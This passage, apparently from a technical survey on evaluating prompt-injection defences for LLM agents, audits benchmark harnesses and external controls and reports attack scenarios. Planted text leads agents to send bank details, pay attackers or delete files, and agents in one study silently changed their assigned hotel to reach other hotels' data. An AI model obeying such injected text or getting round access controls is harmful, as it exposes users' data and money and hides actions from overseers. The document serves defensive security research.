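After its other checks, *AutoRedClaw* also runs each case with a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, and keeps the case only if the attack succeeds. After generating 1,500 cases, it had kept 20.1% of those that try to plant text in the agent's own files and 46.1% of those that start with the text already there. A successful trial is good evidence that the text reached the model, that at least one real model followed it, and that the scorer detected the attack.

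However, this filter makes the suite's attack success rate hard to interpret. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 attacks. Against the trial model, 100 of them succeed 90% of the time and the other 900 succeed 10% of the time, for an average of 18%. Trying each attack once and keeping those that succeed will leave about 90 from each group. If the developers rerun those 180 attacks on the same model, about half will succeed. A second model, against which every attack succeeds 18% of the time, is equally vulnerable to the full set, but only 18% of the filtered attacks will succeed against it, so it will look much safer than the first.

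The published results fit this pattern. Li and colleagues selected 330 cases for a fixed benchmark and ran four models on it. On OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest attack success rate in both main groups of cases. In one group, it planted the attacker's text in its own files in 81.3% of cases, compared with 54.7% to 64.7% for the other models. In the other, it acted on text already there in 90.7% of cases, compared with 44.7% to 72.0%. The filter probably explains some of the gap, but DeepSeek V4 Pro may also be easier to hijack, and these figures can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the selection with another model, or running all four on the unfiltered cases, would help distinguish them.

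The filter also affects comparisons between benchmarks. Li and colleagues present their high attack success rates as an advantage over older suites such as AgentDojo, where no more than 1% of attacks succeeded against either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hard cases are useful for finding weaknesses, but a suite that discards failed attacks will tend to report a higher rate than one that keeps them, even if the agents are equally vulnerable.

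*METAPI* also develops its attacks against a real model, with up to 12 rounds of revision, but it keeps attacks that never worked. Between 71% and 76% of all its attacks succeeded at some point during development, depending on the benchmark. In the main comparison without a defence, the success rates were 44% to 50%. Part of the drop may be because the final runs start from the beginning of the task, so the agent may take another route and not reach the injected text.

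An always-obeying stub can do part of the trial model's job without this bias. If the stub carries out the attacker's action and the scorer counts it, the case is achievable, whether or not any particular model would obey the planted text. The developers can then keep every case that passes and include in the results the cases where real models don't obey. But they would no longer know that each attack works on at least one real model, so some cases might be too weak to distinguish a cautious model from a compliant one.

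### Whether the agent saw the evidence in time

Even when a harness delivers a fault and scores the result correctly, developers can draw the wrong conclusion about the agent. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SSCBench* by planting false information in τ-bench's tool results. In one type of fault, the airline's system reports a reservation change it hasn't made. The agent can discover the error by looking up the reservation again.

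Suppose the agent tells the customer that the change went through. If it had already looked up the reservation, it relied on the false report despite contrary evidence. If it looked up the reservation only afterwards, or never, it failed to check before replying, which is a different weakness. The final message to the customer may be the same in all three cases.

He and colleagues ran five agent configurations and collected 1,191 runs with faults. They included a case only after showing that an agent could find the contrary evidence before it first used the false information, though this didn't guarantee that the agents would find it. Their main analysis of the false booking reports covers 141 runs, and the agent relied on the report in 101. Among those 101 runs, contrary evidence appeared in time in 17, appeared too late in 27, and never appeared in 57. The 101 runs show that false information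 spread into the agents' work, but only the 17 can support a claim that agents disregard evidence they have seen.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted the false report in all 30 of its runs. It didn't look for the contrary evidence and never received it, so the runs don't show whether it would ignore a correction. GPT-5.6-Luna received the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and accepted the false report in only one.

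Small changes to the interface also mattered. When the researchers removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which the agent saw the evidence in time fell from 54 of 115 to zero, and the number in which it accepted the false report rose from 76 to all 115. The agents had mostly stopped checking, but a developer who saw only the acceptance numbers might think they had become more gullible.

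The same reasoning applies to the office assistant. Suppose the company has a policy file that forbids sending bank details outside the company, and a real model sends them anyway. The developers can say that the model disregarded the policy only if it had read the file before it proposed the email. If the assistant opens the supplier's document only after giving its final answer, the harness may record that the planted text arrived and the attack failed, even though the text came too late to influence any decision. A marker check should therefore record when the text reached the model as well as whether it did.

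## Errors found in harnesses that looked sound

Since Chen's work with planted defects, other researchers have found accidental errors in prompt injection tests whose results were already in circulation. These errors lasted because the numbers looked believable. For each one, we can work out whether a stub run would have exposed it and what the stub would have had to do.

### Attacks that never arrived

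In September 2026, Shaw audited an existing benchmark with 43 attacks. Its harness inserted the planted text only if a free-text description of the location matched one of four hardcoded phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning, so 39 of the 43 attacks (91%) never reached the agent. The harness still ran those cases with the test environment's default content and counted each as an attack trial. The reported results therefore reflected one crude attack repeated dozens of times instead of the varied suite intended.

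An always-obeying stub that ignores its input would have scored 100%, as the developers expected, but a stub that obeys only if it finds the text belonging to each case would have scored 4 out of 43, or about 9%.

The attacks have to be run again with delivery working. Rescoring the old results can't fix them, because the records don't show how an agent would have responded to text it never received.

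### Ordinary work scored as an attack

The audited scorer also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent called a tool the attacker wanted it to call, whatever the arguments. Many attacks targeted the database tool, which the user's task often required too, so an office assistant that looked up a supplier to see which forms were missing could be scored as having stolen the bank details.

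Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs in two ways. Scoring by tool name gave 56 successes (21.7%), and scoring by the arguments of the call gave three (1.2%). Since the runs were the same, the scoring rule alone caused the difference.

The fault shows up only with a stub that never obeys the injected instructions but completes the user's task correctly, including the database query, so neither plain stub would have revealed it.

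According to the 2026 survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, four of five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed yes-or-no criteria, such as matching a string or a function call. Such criteria can work well. Shaw's corrected scorer also uses them, but checks details such as the recipient's address.

Undelivered attacks and tool-name scoring together explain much of the audit's most striking correction, which concerns Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The old harness reported that 27 of 43 attacks (62.8%) succeeded against it. In Shaw's corrected harness, the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks and followed it in none. At least 23 of the 27 original successes must have come from cases whose own attack never reached the model.

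However, the correction changed the attacks as well as the scoring. The old suite mostly repeated one blunt instruction, while the new one uses subtler, multi-step attacks, so some of the old successes may have been real. Shaw concludes only that the 62.8% figure doesn't hold up in a valid test. The attacks were static, the suite covers one domain with five tools, and 43 attacks are too few to compare defences on a model that rarely follows injected instructions. The audit covered only one benchmark, and Shaw says the most valuable next step is to count the same defects in other published benchmarks.

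### Agents that could not act

In the audited benchmark, all the cases shared a few emails and files and one database table. Many user tasks referred to files that didn't exist, and when the agent failed to find them, the harness recorded that the defence had wrongly blocked legitimate work. One clue to the error was that the harness recorded many wrongful blocks even for agents with no defence. In Shaw's own recorded runs, counting such failures as wrongful blocks raised the rate from 6.7% to 10.3%.

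An earlier report had given another model, Gemma 4 12B, a wrongful-block rate of 100% and concluded that it couldn't use tools. Shaw gave it ten trivial tool tasks, and it made valid calls in all of them. A scripted reference solution run with no defence would have hit the same missing files. Its failure couldn't have been put down to a lack of skill, so the developers would have known to look for the fault in the environment.

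One model in the audit, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, really couldn't call tools. It wrote ordinary text instead in all ten trivial tasks. Its attack success rate would be zero for that reason alone, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. A stub that does nothing would also score zero, but the developers would still have to screen each real model to find out which ones have the problem.

These errors were hard to notice because the old harness saved only overall percentages, with no record of which tools an agent had called or with what arguments. Even the significance tests used counts reconstructed from rounded percentages. Someone could have discovered the missing records by running any stub and looking for its scripted actions in the log.

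### Broken runs reported as secure

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied Agent Security Bench (ASB), a widely used benchmark, in November 2026, using 400 of its cases. Each case gives an agent, such as a financial analyst, two legitimate tools and one belonging to the attacker. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

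ASB starts each conversation with two system messages, which carry the developer's standing instructions. Two of the models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, accept only one. In four runs, the server rejected all 400 requests before a model processed any of them, but ASB reported an attack success rate of 0% for each run.

A partial failure is harder to spot. One of ASB's defences puts markers called delimiters around the user's task. The server for Mistral-Nemo-12B rejected between 64 and 71 of the 400 requests with this defence, and four without it. ASB reported a 30.0% attack success rate with the defence and 30.5% without, so the defence appeared to make no difference. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

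A scorer with only two verdicts has to record a run that didn't test the agent as either a successful or a failed attack. If it records these runs as failed attacks, every request that a defence breaks counts in the defence's favour. Bounite and Iklassov therefore add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that end in a server error, a rejected request, a crash, or a cut-off before the agent acts. An agent that receives the request and calls no tool still counts as having resisted, because the run did test its response.

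*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which compares single-agent and multi-agent web systems, similarly labels a trial inconclusive if the agent never encountered the attack and gave no security warning. It treats a low attack success rate as evidence of robustness only when most trials exposed the agent to the attack.

Excluding inconclusive cases also creates some uncertainty. In one Mistral-Nemo run with delimiters, 120 of the 329 conclusive cases were successful attacks, or 36.5%. The rate over all 400 cases could be from 30.0% to 47.8%, depending on how the 71 inconclusive ones would have turned out. A report therefore needs to give the number of inconclusive cases next to the rate.

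A stub that returns an error instead of an answer would have revealed ASB's scoring fault immediately. But an ordinary stub accepts any request, so the developers had to connect Gemma to learn that its server rejects requests with two system messages.

### Faults in public benchmarks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, October 2025) tests a simple defence on four public benchmarks: AgentDojo, ASB, InjecAgent and τ-bench. It reports design faults in the first three. The researchers had to add their own attacks to τ-bench.

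In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text overwrote information that the user's task required. In one task, the agent has to pay a bill, but the attack replaces the items and amounts on it, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't pay correctly. Some success checks were also too strict. One required exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so an agent failed if it sent the right message and then another. After the researchers corrected both kinds of error, the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

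A reference solution run with the attack in place might have caught the overwritten bill, but only if its script took the amount from the document. If the script already contained the amount, the stub would pay correctly without reading the bill, and the case would pass. To catch the strict inbox check, the tester would need a variant that sends a second message.

ASB had a more serious problem. It lets the agent choose tools while planning, then adds the attacker's tool even if the agent didn't choose it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose freely from a set that still included the attacker's tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. Their main results list 68.8% for GPT-4o without a defence, so the starting rate is uncertain, but the drop is large either way.

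This harness would have passed tests with the usual stubs, because the always-obeying stub calls the attacker's tool and scores a success, and the never-obeying stub doesn't. A stub that records which tools the harness offers could show that one of them was never chosen. Whether this is a fault depends on the attacker the developers have in mind. Someone who can install tools in the agent's software might well force one into the list, but someone who can only plant text in a document can't.

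ASB's measure of usefulness was also easy to satisfy because it checked only whether the agent called certain expected tools, not their order or arguments. Llama 3.3 70B called every available tool at every step and got a perfect score when there was no attack. Pydantic's simplest stub also calls every tool, so one run with it would have exposed the problem.

InjecAgent measures attack success but not usefulness. On its stronger set of attacks, a detector that flags suspicious text reduced GPT-4o's attack success rate to 0%. The same detector also achieved 0% on τ-bench, which does measure usefulness, but the agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks with the detector, compared with 51.7% without it. A stub that does nothing would also score a perfect 0% on InjecAgent, and no other metric there would show that it was useless.

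More broadly, the researchers criticized the attacks as too weak. A filter that removes instructions from tool results was enough to reduce the attack success rate against GPT-4o to zero on AgentDojo and τ-bench. Stubs that always obey injected instructions can't reveal this weakness because they respond the same way to weak and persuasive attacks.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* also criticises the user tasks. Most can be completed by following the original request, without any decision based on what the agent reads along the way. A defence can then crudely block tool results and still appear to preserve usefulness. Stubs are a good way to find such tasks. If a script written from the user's request alone completes the task without using any tool result, the task is too simple to test that kind of defence.

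It is only partly clear whether the benchmarks' developers have fixed these faults. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote corrections for AgentDojo and ASB, but not for InjecAgent. A year later, Bounite and Iklassov tested a version of ASB that still inserted the attacker's tool, although it may not have been the newest.

AgentDojo's developers had corrected other errors before the critique. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* lists several rounds of fixes to its checks, including a fix to a check that could miss an attack the model had carried out correctly. NIST also fixed bugs in its own copy and removed some low-quality tasks, and AgentDojo's developers adopted most of the fixes. The newest release listed dates from around May 2025, and Ecosyste.ms last synced its record of the code that August, two months before the critique, so we can't tell from these records whether a later version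 fixed the overwritten bills or the strict inbox checks. It would be wise for anyone using AgentDojo to run the reference solutions on their own copy.

### The order of the tools

The errors so far come from code that treats every agent the same way. Bounite and Iklassov also found an error that depends on how a model reacts.

ASB is written in Python, which stores some collections in an order that depends on a number called the hash seed. Python picks a new seed each time it starts unless the user fixes one. ASB passed the tool names through such a collection, so the seed determined where the attacker's tool appeared in the list. In one case, with Llama 3.1 8B acting as a psychological counsellor, the same attack on the same task failed under one seed and succeeded under another.

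Across seven agents, changing only the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, while repeating a run with the same seed on the same server altered none. The attack success rate moved by no more than five points because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Gemma-3-27B's rate was 8.2% under two seeds, even though 7% of its verdicts differed.

To confirm the cause, the researchers compared 20,770 pairs of runs in which an agent faced the same case under two seeds. The verdicts agreed in all 5,439 pairs where the seeds happened to produce the same tool order, and disagreed in 1,313 of the other 15,331.

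Sorting the tools alphabetically would keep their order fixed but introduce a bias. The names of ASB's attacker tools begin with capital letters and those of its legitimate tools with lowercase letters. A standard computer sort puts capitals first, so it lists the attacker tools before the legitimate ones. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 118 of 400 attacks succeeded with the sorted list reversed and 193 with it sorted, an increase of almost 19 percentage points. Two other agents' rates rose by about 6.5 points, and the remaining four changed by 2.5 points or less. The order also changed the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, which was 0.4 points under one order and 12.6 under the other.

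Bounite and Iklassov recommend shuffling the tools separately for each case, using a random key that the tester records, and averaging over several keys. With twelve keys, Llama averaged 38.1%. That is a fair summary if the attacker can't influence the order, but the 48.2% from the sorted list is more relevant if the attacker can choose the tool's position. The same model followed none of the attacks in Shaw's suite, so neither figure is a general measure of how easily it can be hijacked.

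A stub with a fixed script would not have revealed any of this. It calls a tool by name regardless of where the tool is listed, so none of the 400 verdicts would change with the seed or the tool order. Developers might take this consistency as proof that the harness is stable.

A stub that records its input would at least show that the order changes. In a similar check, Bounite and Iklassov replayed 726 AgentDojo cases without calling a model and found 35 in which the seed changed what the agent would see. They needed a real model to learn whether the change mattered, and for Llama 3.1 8B it altered 6 of the 35 outcomes. A stub that always calls the first tool on the list would make ASB's rate go from 0% to 100% when the order was reversed. This would prove that order can matter but greatly overstate the effect on all seven real agents.

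Stubs also conceal other sources of variation. When Bounite and Iklassov asked seven language models to approve or block 98 proposed actions, six changed their decision on at least 17% of the actions when the same evidence came in a different order. A stub judge with a prepared verdict would give the same answer in any order. The server can also affect verdicts. On InjecAgent, verdicts from two copies of the same model, running with identical settings, differed in 116 of 397 cases. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers reached through Google's public service, repeating an identical ASB run changed 13.8% of the verdicts, and they couldn't separate the seed's effect from this variation.

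The table matches each error with the stub that would reveal it and the question that would remain for a real model.

| Error | Stub that would reveal it | Question left for a real model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text never arrives | Obeys only if it finds the text | Does the model open the right document? |
| Scorer checks only the tool's name | Does the user's task and ignores the attack | How often does the model use that tool in ordinary work? |
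| Files needed for the task are missing | Follows the reference solution with no defence | Can the model do the task once the files exist? |
| Inactive agent looks secure | Does nothing | Can this model call tools? |
| Failed request counts as a failed attack | Returns an error | Does this model's server accept the requests? |
| Attack overwrites the user's data | Takes its answer from the data | How often does the model fail for other reasons? |
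| Usefulness score counts tool calls | Calls every tool | Does the model do this too? |
| Harness adds the attacker's tool | Records the tools offered | Would the model have chosen the tool? |
| Tool order affects the verdict | None with a fixed script | How strongly does the model favour tools listed early? |
| Attacks are too weak | None | How often does the model obey them? |

Developers who ran only a plain always-obeying stub and checked only the attack success rate would probably have found none of these errors, because the rate would have stayed at 100% despite them.

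### When a change in the rate belongs to the defence

If changing the seed alone can shift the attack success rate by five points, a small improvement after adding a defence may be due to the seed. ASB's "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after every tool result, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate by 4.5 points under one seed and 1.8 points under another. Bounite and Iklassov devised a test for when such a drop can be attributed to the defence.

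The tester runs the agent with and without the defence, each under two seeds. Let m₁ be the share of verdicts that the change of seed alters without the defence, and m₂ the share it alters with the defence. If Δ is the difference between the two attack success rates, the test credits the defence only when

|Δ| > m₁ + m₂

under both seeds. For Llama and the sandwich defence, the seed changed 59 of 400 verdicts without the defence and 44 with it. The margin is therefore (59 + 44)/400, or 25.8 points, far more than either observed drop.

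The margin assumes the worst case, in which every changed verdict moves the difference the same way. Each one moves a success rate by 0.25 points in a suite of 400, so all 103 would move the difference by 25.8 points, though changes usually cancel in part. A difference larger than the margin keeps its sign under any other seed or ordering that alters no more verdicts than the measured change did. Some details alter more, and the margin doesn't cover them. Sorting the list instead of reversing it altered 93 of Llama's verdicts without a defence, compared with 59 for the change of seed.

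The researchers applied the test to three defences on six agents, and five of the 18 combinations passed. A warning placed around the user's task lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate by 26.2 and 25.1 points, well above the margin of 6.2. Delimiters passed on two agents, but they lowered the rate for Qwen3.5-9B and raised it by 18.0 and 20.5 points for Qwen3-8B.

Such a strict test also rejects real effects. The sandwich defence failed it on Llama, so the researchers compared the agent with and without the defence under the same eight new shuffles of the tools. The rate was lower with the defence in all eight, by 4.8 points on average (p = 0.016). This paired comparison can detect small effects, but only if the tester draws the shuffles at random and runs both versions under the same conditions.

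A drop that passes either test may still not mean that the agent resists attacks better. Of the 110 attacks that the warning stopped on Mistral-Nemo-12B under one seed, 76 ended without the agent calling any tool. The share of cases in which it used a tool fell from 94.6% to 40.8%. The warning did help when the agent still acted, cutting the attack success rate in those cases from 32.8% to 11.9%. Testing with a stub could not have shown that the warning would make this model stop acting in more than half of the cases.

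## Testing external controls with a model assumed to be compromised

The warning given to Mistral-Nemo-12B worked by changing the model's behavior, so only runs with that model could show its effect. An external control treats a proposed action the same way whether it came from a hijacked model or a script. Stubs are most useful here, because a tester can use one to send the control forbidden actions directly and see whether it blocks them.

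### The case for leaving the model out

Baig and colleagues (September 2026) consider measuring how often injections succeed "orthogonal rather than necessary", because their defence must hold even when the attacker controls the model completely. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) calls testing under this assumption "assume-compromise evaluation". Fokou adopted it because three real models refused every harmful request in early runs, which left the control with nothing to block.

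The results for different models show why Baig and colleagues didn't want to rely on a model's behaviour. When they had tested only Claude models, resistance to injection looked strong, but older GPT and Gemini models obeyed many of the same attacks. Newer GPT models resisted where an older one had not, so the share of attacks that a company's model obeys could change greatly if the company switched models or its supplier updated one, even if the company's own code stayed the same.

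They also compared two defences against the plausible request for another hotel's data. In the first, the agent could still name any hotel its login covered but had a standing instruction not to. Nothing leaked in 33 trials, which is consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 10%, and more trials would narrow that estimate. In the second, the tool accepted no call for another hotel in 56 trials. That result doesn't depend on the number of trials, because the tool had no field for naming a hotel.

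### A rule for the office assistant's email

Suppose the company's software sends an email only if every recipient is in the staff directory. The developers script three calls: one that sends the bank details to an outside address, one that puts the outside address in the copy field, and one that mixes staff and outside addresses. They also script an ordinary email to a colleague, which must go through, since a control that blocked everything would pass the other tests.

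Tests this simple can catch serious faults. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model turns a written policy into fixed rules, and ordinary software then checks each tool call against them. In one set of rules for AgentDojo's office tasks, the rule against unknown recipients looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool's field was called "recipients". The rule therefore never applied to email, and a single scripted email to an unknown address would have exposed the problem. Most of the other rules in the set had similar faults, and the attack success rate was 7.7%, compared with 7.3% without any control.

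In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested software that admits a record to an agent's memory only if it has a valid cryptographic tag and a recent date. In one scripted case, the software accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because its calculated age was negative. The same collection of cases listed 473 attacks, but only 33 ran against the software. The test harness recorded the other 440 as stopped, although they never reached the software. Developers should therefore check the control's own log to confirm that it received each scripted call.

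The developers still have to reason from the rule to extend the result from the scripted emails to all outside addresses. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) asks a real model to invent tool names that might get past a control, and argues that a stronger model would produce only "more inventive denials". That is correct if the control accepts only names that exactly match an entry on a list, but the guarantee comes from the exact matching, and the invented names test whether the code implements it.

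### Harm that the rule permits

An attack can also work through internal email. The planted passage might make the office assistant email a colleague in accounts to say that a supplier has changed banks, with the attacker's account number as the new one. The recipient is in the directory, so the control correctly lets the email through, and the colleague may then pay the attacker.

Real agents cause harm through actions the control allows. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that allowed payments only to people the user had named or had dealt with before. It stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack trials the agent followed the attacker's instructions and paid someone already in the user's payment history. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 trials, and the payments totaled $41,250. Leong gave agents permission to delete files in one folder and planted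 instructions to delete files there. The agents did so in 31 of 42 trials, and the control didn't block them because they had permission.

A rule may also be weaker than the policy it is meant to enforce. One policy in *NOMOS* allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested that event, but the rule checked only whether the user had requested some change. So when a user asked the agent to send an email, an attacker could get an event added to the calendar. The developers could catch this fault with a stub, but only if they tested an unrequested event alongside a legitimate request for something else.

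The control also depends on trustworthy sources of information. *Agenra* (2026) presents a rule checker with mathematical proofs for its core functions, but warns that a compromised directory could supply the wrong address even if the checker follows its rule perfectly. The office assistant's control would have the same problem if the attacker could add an entry to the staff directory.

Finally, the agent may have another way to send the data, such as uploading files to a website. Baig and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on four assumptions:

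- All data leaves through the checked path.
- The login system grants each user the right hotels.
- Nothing changes a user's permitted hotels during a connection.
- No connection passes from one user to another.

No list of blocked calls can establish these. For the first, the researchers analysed the server's source code and found that every tool that reads the database goes through the module that applies the hotel restriction.

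### What real models can add

The agents in Baig and colleagues' experiment broke the third assumption. In the 12 trials where they obtained another hotel's data by a route outside the tool, they had changed which hotel the test set-up treated as theirs. None told the user. The researchers' first detection method found only five of the 12 cases.

The security argument didn't depend on how often models obeyed, but these runs were still useful because they tested whether the control was the only way to the data. A single success by another route was enough to show that it wasn't, but finding none would not have ruled out another route. Claude, for example, never used the other route, even in 15 trials where the researchers gave it general access to files and commands, so a company that had tested only Claude could have missed the gap.

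Leong says that including a model tests the control on the arguments that models actually produce. The study included 1,350 trials in an isolated file system, of which 600 reached a model. Agents tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the control stopped every attempt. In 34 of these attempts, the path appeared to be inside the folder but led outside it, so a control that checked only the text of the path would have allowed them.

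However, scripted tests were enough to find that weakness. Leong also ran nine scripted paths, and the simpler control failed on both paths that used the same trick. The model runs added evidence that agents would make such calls when planted text contained instructions to do so. They also included a case the scripts had not covered, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made three calls to a code-running tool that wasn't on the control's list of restricted tools. The calls did no harm because the test environment returned a prepared answer without running anything, but a developer who saw them would know to check what the control would do if the tool were real.

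Real models can also expose errors in scoring. Yu and colleagues tested the same rules with two models, Gemma 4 26B and Llama 3.3 70B. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the reported attack success rate with the control was 0.0% for Gemma and 10.5% for Llama. All 11 of Llama's apparent successes came from one three-step attack. The control had blocked every step, but AgentDojo scores that attack by the calls the agent requests, so it counted the blocked calls. Llama continued after each refusal until it had requested all three calls, which Gemma never did. Counting only attacks that the software carried out, the success rate was 0.0% for both models. An always-obeying stub would have revealed the error only if its script continued after a refusal.

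The opposite error also occurred in nine of Llama's 560 attack trials on the office tasks, where the control let through deletions that the attacker had ordered, including 37 of the user's emails. AgentDojo counted these attacks as failures because the attacker's final goal, which also required sending data out, wasn't met.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a company could change the agent's model without rewriting the rules, but they claim this only for the two models they tested. Their caution is reasonable because models differ in which permitted calls they make, and some of those calls are harmful.

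### The cost in useful work

To find out what a control costs, developers need to test it on legitimate work as well as attacks.

Leong's largest test of enforcement had 4,500 trials with three models: 3,750 with attacks, divided equally among five defence conditions, and 750 without. The attack success rate was 18.5% with no defence and 0.0% under full enforcement. But the software used labels showing each request's source to block the requests before it called a model, so a stub that always obeys would also have scored 0.0%. Full enforcement also blocked every legitimate request for a restricted action that came from the user or a tool, which would prevent an office assistant from doing much of the work the company bought it to do.

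*NOMOS* reports a wide range of costs. The table gives its results for Gemma on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Attack success, no control | Attack success, with control | Ordinary tasks completed, no control | Ordinary tasks completed, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
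| Office | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The small drops for banking and travel could be due to chance. The loss on Slack is far too large for that. It happens because the control allows the agent to send things only to people, channels and addresses the user has named. Slack users often ask for something like a summary of an article a colleague posted, without giving the link. The agent has to find the link in a message, where an attacker's link would also appear, and the control can't distinguish the two. Of the five successful attacks on travel tasks, four needed only a sentence in the agent's reply, which a control on tool calls can't stop, and the fifth was the calendar event.

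Blocking can sometimes help with ordinary work. In a separate set of airline tasks, an agent that breaks the airline's policy often fails the task too. Gemma completed 23% of these tasks in all three attempts without the control and 37% with it.

Developers can partly estimate how much a control would interfere with legitimate work without running a model again. Yu and colleagues recorded an agent working without the control, then checked which of its calls the rules would have refused. One rule they wrote during development had passed every check of its structure, but it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests the agent made in runs where it completed the task. A replay like this is more informative than a script because it uses calls from a real model, but it can't show whether the agent would have found another way to finish after a refusal.

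Test settings can distort the results of live runs. In Leong's isolated file system, a limit of 500 tokens (pieces of text) per response often cut Claude Sonnet 5 off, which made it look both less useful and safer than it was. It carried out an authorised deletion in only 25 of 50 trials, compared with 49 of 50 when the limit was 4,096. The longer limit also raised the number of harmful deletions within the permitted folder from 31 to 36 out of 42.

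### When a model writes the rules

In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* argued that researchers had validated external controls only on static benchmarks, whose attacks were fixed in advance. Defences inside the model had also looked strong on such benchmarks until attackers adapted to them. The paper acknowledges some exceptions, including adaptive tests by the developers of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against a list of permissions.

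The critics then tested Progent themselves with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent did no better, succeeding in 2.6% of trials. The critics say a likely reason is that the changes meant to fool Progent also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They therefore don't treat the result as proof that Progent would withstand a better attack. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

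Two other studies mostly support external controls. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks. With an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences kept the success rate of static attacks near zero, but only Progent did so against adaptive attacks. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, while a check in ordinary application code let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks.

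Baig and colleagues and the critics disagree less than it seems, because they were considering different kinds of control. The office assistant's directory rule is fixed, so an attacker who adapts can change which emails the model proposes, but not whether the control allows a given email. In Progent, a language model writes the permissions for each task and, in the default settings that the critics used, can add more after reading what the tools return. The attacker can try to get that model to allow the harmful action. Replacing the agent with a stub would leave this second model untested.

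Progent's permissions are written for the task at hand, so they can allow work that a fixed rule would block, but they can also leave gaps. When Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, and 12 of the 16 successes came from two requests to pay a bill. The user hadn't said which account to pay, so the permissions didn't specify one. The fixed rule in *NOMOS* blocked payments to the attacker's account in both tasks, but in one of them it also blocked the legitimate payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill.

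The system in *NOMOS* also uses a model to write rules, but only once, from the company's policy, before the agent starts work, so an attacker who plants text in a bill can't influence the rules. They may still be wrong. Without automatic checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work as intended. One retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two it needed to do so. A more capable model made some of the same kinds of mistake. Because the finished rules don't change during a task, developers can inspect them and test them with stubs.

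Suppose the company wants its office assistant to email suppliers as well as staff, and has a second model select which addresses each task needs. The original test was strong because it assumed the model was compromised, so the developers would have to assume the same of the second model. It could then approve the attacker's address, and the control would send the bank details there. A fixed limit would restore part of the guarantee, for example by letting the second model choose only from supplier addresses that an employee had already verified. The developers could test that limit with stubs, but they would need real models to measure how often the second model chooses the wrong supplier and how much ordinary work the limit prevents.

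## One harness run with a simulated model and then with real ones

Running the same harness with a simulated model and then with real ones is the most direct way to learn what the simulated model can predict. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) reports such a comparison. The harness has 13 tasks and 12 harmless imitations of tools, including tools for sending email, deleting files and changing the settings of industrial equipment.

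The tests covered two kinds of defence. The first kind tries to influence the model or filter what it reads. It includes a warning in the prompt; "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it; and a detector, a language model that judges whether text contains an attack. The second kind consists of four external controls of increasing strictness. The weakest allows any call to a listed tool. The next two also check the arguments of each call, one carelessly and one carefully. The strictest allows only the actions that the user's task requires and restricts where confidential data can go.

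### The assumed formula

The simulated model obeys planted text with probability

P(obey) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + u + b·s − δ))

Here s is the strength of the attack, b sets how much that strength matters, a is the model's general tendency to obey, u adjusts for the task, and δ is the reduction from a defence in the prompt. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve, so a stronger attack always succeeds more often.

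The researchers set a to −1.1 and b to 1. If u is zero, the simulated model obeys an attack of strength 0 in 25% of trials and an attack of strength 2 in 71%. They assumed a δ of 1.5 for the warning, which lowers the 71% to 35%, and a δ of 2.3 for the warning and spotlighting together, which lowers it to 20%. They also assumed that these defences weaken with each attempt when an attacker keeps trying.

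They labelled all of this as assumption and checked how much the chosen values mattered. Across 200 random settings of the formula, the strictest control let through 5.4% to 7.7% of five-attempt campaigns, while the warning let through 54% to 100% (both ranges leave out the most extreme 10% of settings). The result for the control therefore didn't depend much on the chosen values. But all 200 settings used the same formula, so this check couldn't show whether the curve had the wrong shape.

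### Testing the calibration code on a fake model

Aljumaily and colleagues wrote code that estimates a, b and δ from a model's responses, so that measured values could replace the assumed ones. They first ran it on a simulated model that followed the formula with known values.

| | True value | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to obey (a) | −1.1 | −0.76 | −1.40 to −0.19 |
| Effect of attack strength (b) | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.36 to 1.01 |
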